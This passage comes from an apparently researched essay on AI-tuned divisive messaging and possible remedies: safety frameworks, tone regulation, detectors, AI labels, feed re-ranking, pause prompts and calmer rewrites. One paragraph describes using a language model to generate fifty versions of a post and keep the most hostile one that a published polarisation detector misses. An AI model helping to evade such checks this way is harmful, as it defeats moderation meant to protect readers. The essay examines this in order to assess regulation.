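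Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and this could plausibly cause severe, large-scale harm. The definition refers to changes "over the course of interactions with the model", so it mainly covers conversations. A tool that produced thousands of hill posts might never come near the threshold, even if the posts together did some damage.

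Anthropic left persuasion out of the commitments in its October 2024 framework because it judged that researchers didn't yet understand the risk well enough. Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. OpenAI therefore has to assess harmful manipulation, although it no longer tracks that risk in its own framework.

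These frameworks reasonably concentrate on extreme abilities, because their purpose is to prevent catastrophes. But small models can write the hill post, and stopping the release of a more powerful model wouldn't change that.

### Whether to regulate tone

The hill post breaks almost no rules because it is true, legal and mild. Nonea argues that this is a weakness in regulation, because people become radicalised in small steps, each of which can avoid breaking any rule about illegal or false content. Governments may therefore have to consider regulating qualities that people can recognise but can't verify objectively, such as polarising language. Nonea found no direct legal precedent for regulating such language.

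Nonea defined polarisation, for the people who labelled the articles, as a text's likelihood of provoking a strong emotional response directed at a person, group or category of people. The hill post meets this definition, and so does the care-home post, which directs anger at the council. The definition also separates intentional from incidental polarisation, but the care-home post would count as intentional because its writer means to make readers angry with the council.

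Vagueness is a practical problem as well as a legal one. In Nonea's project, people's judgements of particular patterns correlated with each other at roughly 0.6 to 0.8, which is respectable for such a vague idea. The software's scores correlated with people's at only about 0.5, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation in human judgements. The software learned from just 101 articles, and a larger set would probably improve it.

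Even a much better detector would make many mistakes. Suppose 10% of posts are polarising, roughly the share in the X experiment's feeds, and a tool correctly classifies 90% of posts of either kind. Out of 1,000 posts, it would flag:

Polarising posts: 100 × 0.9 = 90

Other posts: 900 × 0.1 = 90

Half of the flagged posts would be false positives, so such a tool would be a poor basis for punishing anyone. A platform could still use it to measure whether its feed is becoming more divisive over time, because the platform can correct a total for a known error rate.

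A public detector would also be easy to cheat. Nonea argues that a regulator would have to publish the software, its training data and a way to query it, since people have a right to know how a legally binding judgement works. Writers could then test a post and adjust it until it passed. A language model makes this easy, because it can produce fifty versions and keep the most hostile one that the detector misses. Nonea suggests that governments could outlaw such gaming, as US law forbids splitting up bank transactions to avoid reporting rules. But a court would struggle to tell evasion from compliance, because a writer who removes an insult to satisfy the detector has also done what the regulator wanted.

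A rule about tone might remove useful information from messages like the care-home post. Readers learn from the post's anger how serious the matter is. "The council is reviewing heating provision" would be calmer but less informative. People with a serious grievance also have more reason to sound angry than the officials who caused it, so a rule that treated both sides' tone equally would restrict the people with the grievance more.

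Enforcement might be unequal anyway. The council has an incentive to report the care-home post as polarising, and some officials would be tempted to treat their own side more leniently. The public may not correct them. A study by Seulki Lee-Geiller, described in the University at Albany's *Study* (2026), found that voters' views of campaign AI depend on which party they believe is using it. The Oversight Board found a related bias in AI models, which were less likely to criticise governments that restrict speech.

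These objections apply much less to a ban on false deadlines in political fundraising. An investigator can check whether donations closed at midnight without judging how angry people should be. Such a ban would stop the deadline email and still allow the care-home post. But it would not stop the hill post, and neither would any other rule that depends on proving a statement false.

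## Labels, feed changes and calming rewrites as remedies

Some remedies don't require proving a message false, so they could apply to a true but divisive one like the hill post. Platforms can label AI text, change which posts they show, or ask people to pause before they post or share. Writers and publishers can use language models to make messages calmer. Each remedy needs its own evidence because the possible effects differ. A label might make a message less persuasive, a changed feed might leave readers less hostile, and a pause might prevent some impulsive sharing.

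### Labels and persuasion

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Everyone assigned the same policy read the same text. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

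Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100 after people read the messages. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this effect by only 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the bottom of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the effect. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so they hadn't overlooked it.

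Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people hold firm views, and asked GPT-4o for arguments based on evidence and expert opinion. They suspect that a label would reduce a message's persuasiveness more if the message had a personal, human-sounding style. The word "expert" in the label may also have reassured readers. The experiment is good evidence that a label won't stop a calm, factual message from persuading people, but it didn't test emotionally charged messages.

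A British experiment reported in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found a similar pattern. Its 3,861 adult participants saw an article about universal basic income, with or without a label attributing it to ChatGPT. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but didn't change support for it. The label's effects did not differ between one-sided and balanced articles.

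*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-generated. This needn't conflict with the other results, because readers can consider an argument weak and still move towards its conclusion.

### Labels and sharing

Labels have a clearer effect on engagement. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label lowered headlines' accuracy ratings and people's willingness to share them. This held for true and false headlines, whether a person or a model had written them. In the first experiment, the drop was 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a label saying "false".

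The second experiment explains much of the drop. People assumed that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. When the researchers explained that AI had only improved the clarity and style, or had only written a first draft, the label no longer made readers sceptical. This weakens the case for using labels to restrain tuning. The residents wrote their own notice and used a model to reword it, so an accurate label might have no effect. A vague label would work by misleading readers about what the AI did.

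Labels may work differently on emotional posts. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes two experiments at Copenhagen Business School with almost 700 participants. Emotional engagement with emotional posts was about 24 percentage points lower when they were labelled as AI-enhanced and 46 points lower when they were labelled as AI-generated. For factual posts, the drops were 13 and 27 points. The researchers think people expect a real person behind an emotional post. That would make labels most effective against charged wording, but the examples of emotional content are things like a travel influencer's sunset, and someone who already resents the newcomers may not care whether a person or AI worded a complaint about them.

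AI labels don't always reduce engagement. *Made with AI* reports lower engagement after TikTok introduced AI disclosures, and also in six experiments. But in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested labels on misleading AI images with 7,579 Americans. A plain "AI-generated" label made people believe a post less but barely changed what they said they would do with it.

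Labels mainly disadvantage honest users. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) points out that lost engagement could discourage people from disclosing that they used AI. Unlabelled posts may also benefit. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which seeing labels on some posts made the unlabelled ones seem more authentic. The labels also made people less willing to share posts whose claims were true. A resident who discloses using AI to tidy up a polite notice could therefore lose readers to a neighbour who used it to write an insult and hid the fact.

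Platforms also lose engagement when content is labelled, which gives them a reason to make labels easy to miss. Michael Wessel, one of the Copenhagen researchers, cites Meta figures suggesting that only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. EU law now requires some labels, but that doesn't guarantee that anybody notices them.

### A different feed on Bluesky

A change to the feed affects divisive posts whoever wrote them, so the platform doesn't need to know whether someone used AI. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment by William Brady and colleagues on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. The researchers recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans and randomly gave each one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election:

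- an engagement feed, which favoured posts the user seemed likely to react to
- a newest-first feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters, and more to constructive posts

Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a lower figure, 57.3%, for political posts after the election, so the 80% may refer mainly to outrage. The diversified feed showed people less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed did, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

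The engagement feed also made users think people in their network disliked the other party more. Believing that others are more hostile isn't the same as becoming more hostile. In one respect, users erred in the opposite direction, by underestimating how acceptable others found toxic posts. Brady suggests they had seen so many arguments under such posts that they assumed most people disapproved.

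The researchers deliberately penalised posts that Google's Perspective software classified as toxic, according to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. Some of the fall in toxic posts was therefore a direct result of the new feed's design. Kellogg Insight treats the fall as a welcome side effect of a feed that turned down the loudest accounts without judging content. The rule about frequent posters did ignore content, since it applied to anyone who posted more than five times in 24 hours.

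The supplement also bears on whether a company could afford such a feed. Participants used Bluesky about as actively with each feed, but they had to log in twice a day and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, which would have partly hidden any drop in use. The higher enjoyment is encouraging, but Bluesky's audience leans left, and the result doesn't show how many advertisements people would have seen.

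### Six months on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative feed rankings against the usual ones on Facebook, Reddit and X. Each of the 9,386 American participants had one of the alternatives or the usual ranking for up to six months, and could come and go as they liked. Some alternatives promoted "bridging" posts, which showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion or were likely to interest both parties. Another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

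Affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five alternatives, which is tiny but statistically significant. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues call this similar to the 2.1-point gain in the earlier X re-ranking experiment, but that gain was in warmth towards the other party alone. Here, part of the change came from people cooling towards their own party, so warmth towards the other party rose by less than 1.5 points.

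Two alternatives each reduced polarisation significantly. One added news, and the other promoted bridging posts while demoting insults, outrage and attacks on groups. Promoting bridging posts without demoting anything had no significant effect, although the difference between the two bridging versions could be due to chance. None of this changed people's empathy for the other side or their support for political violence.

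The changes had small, mixed effects on how long people used the platforms. People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences overall. Adding news accounted for much of that decline, while pushing down hostile posts caused no significant decline. A company choosing between these two alternatives, which were the most effective, would therefore have a good reason to prefer pushing down hostile posts.

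The extension worked only on desktop computers, and it couldn't affect what people chose to write. If a whole platform changed its ranking, politicians and journalists might adapt their posts, as Stray and colleagues expect. A model trained on engagement data from that platform would then learn from calmer examples. This is plausible but untested, and writers may be slow to change. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) found that people shared toxic posts almost as much as before when their feeds were no longer personalised. Sharing fell most among those who had previously seen the most toxic content.

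### Prompts that make people pause

The best test of a pause before posting comes from Twitter. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) enrolled 219,052 users who were about to send an offensive reply. Half saw a message asking whether they wanted to review the reply, with buttons to send, edit or delete it. Over six weeks, these users sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20. They sent about as many replies in total, so Twitter lost very little activity.

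People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. They became less likely to revise or cancel a reply each time they saw the prompt, so a permanent prompt might have a smaller effect than a six-week test suggests.

Katsaros and colleagues designed the prompt for people in a "hot state", who might regret a reply minutes later. Someone who asks a model for a more divisive notice, reads three versions and picks the harshest has already had time to reconsider. The hill post probably wouldn't have triggered the prompt anyway, because Twitter's software looked for things like threats, sexual harassment and attacks on individuals.

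A pause makes more sense for people who share such a post. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports a 33-million-person experiment in which Meta replaced a few of the ads that Facebook users saw with reminders to think about accuracy. The reminder made people who had shared misinformation in the previous week 2.6% less likely to share it in the next hour. Based on the published figures, that is a drop from about 219 people in every 10,000 to 213. There was no detectable effect over three weeks.

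More frequent reminders did somewhat better. On Twitter, about three a day for at least eight days reduced the chance of sharing low-quality content by 3.7% to 6.3% among active users who had recently shared such material. To show these reminders, a platform would have to give up advertising space every day. The reminders also target inaccurate content, and the hill post is accurate.

Other researchers have tested prompts meant to help people regulate their emotions. In *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025), 66% of people who had chosen to share a false post still did so after a prompt designed to distract them, and 70% after one that asked them to take another perspective. With an existing type of prompt, 78% still shared it. A few people would probably have changed their minds if they had simply been asked again, without any prompt.

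Su, Zierau and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Aware Moderation*, showed people a dashboard of their own or other people's emotions before they commented on abortion. Hate speech fell, but the comments expressed more anger, fear and sadness. This would be a good result if people were describing their feelings instead of insulting each other. The evidence is limited because the main study had only 103 participants. The paper's total of 211 includes two preliminary studies.

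### Calmer wording from the same models

A model can also help people phrase messages more kindly. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, paired 1,574 people who disagreed about gun control for online chats. In some chats, GPT-3 offered one person more civil ways to phrase a message before sending it, for example by first restating the other person's point. The person could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion. The suggestions improved how people rated the conversations and made them more willing to respect their opponents' right to a different view, but didn't change their opinions on gun control.

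Calming rewrites are close to the reverse of direct tuning. The writer keeps the same position but changes the wording to reduce hostility, and each suggestion costs almost nothing. The main limitation is that people have to want to use them. Two strangers in a chat each have a reason to make themselves understood, but the author of a divisive notice may not care how the newcomers feel.

In *Using Generative AI to Increase Skeptics' Engagement with Climate Science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025) had a Llama model reword headlines about climate research so that they wouldn't clash with the views of someone who thinks climate change isn't happening. Two thousand Americans then used a simulated social media feed containing either the original or the reworded headlines.

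Among the 469 sceptics, rewording raised upvotes for climate headlines by 11 percentage points and bookmarks by 7, although the bookmark result could be due to chance. Participants then read one of the climate articles they had bookmarked. Their beliefs moved towards the scientific consensus by 0.8 to 2.7 points out of 100, but the shift was no larger for people who had seen the reworded headlines. Any benefit of rewording would therefore have to come from getting more sceptics to open the articles.

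None of the five reworded headlines printed in the paper mentions climate change, which may be why sceptics liked them. One original headline said that climate change is worsening aircraft turbulence and that studying birds could help. The new version was "Birds May Hold the Key to Predicting Turbulent Skies". An upvote for it may show an interest in birds more than an openness to climate science.

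Another original defended climate science and said a satellite timelapse doesn't disprove sea level rise. It became "Experts Say Satellite Images Alone Can't Detect Sea Level Rise". A sceptic who read only that headline could take it as a reason to doubt that the sea is rising.

Bago and colleagues had a professional fact-checker review 47 of the reworded headlines, and the fact-checker rejected 19 as not relevant or accurate enough. A newspaper that copied the method would still need to check its headlines just as carefully, because about two in five might otherwise fall short of the same standard. There was some evidence that sceptics were more likely to regret bookmarking an article when they had chosen it from a reworded headline. The researchers think the new headlines may have led them to articles that were more alarming than they expected.

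### What separates a remedy from the problem

Both of these projects also tuned messages. Neither good intentions nor accuracy distinguishes them from the library group, since that group also believes in its cause and the hill post is accurate. Making a message calmer isn't always good either, since a council could use the gun-control tool to tone down the care-home post.

A more useful test is whether the message would still work if everyone affected knew how it had been reworded and why. The gun-control suggestions mostly pass, because the writer sees each one and a reader who found out would probably not mind the attempt to be polite. The climate headlines do less well, because they seem to work partly by leaving out the subject that sceptics avoid. The hill post fails, because it would be much less effective if readers knew that three of the four councillors who opposed the closure also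 live on the hill.

Feed changes raise the same problem on a larger scale. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, one of the two rankings that reduced polarisation most moves posts expressing moral outrage lower in the feed, so it could bury the care-home post along with the divisive library notice. The Bluesky rule about frequent posters could hide a council's hourly flood warnings. Publishers who train a model to balance engagement against polarisation face a similar choice, because somebody has to decide how much weight each gets.

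Bluesky offers one way to share that power, since users can subscribe to any of thousands of feeds that other people have built. Readers who want less outrage can choose a feed that ranks it lower, without a company or government imposing that choice on everyone. But people who enjoy hostile posts, and probably share the most of them, have little reason to switch.
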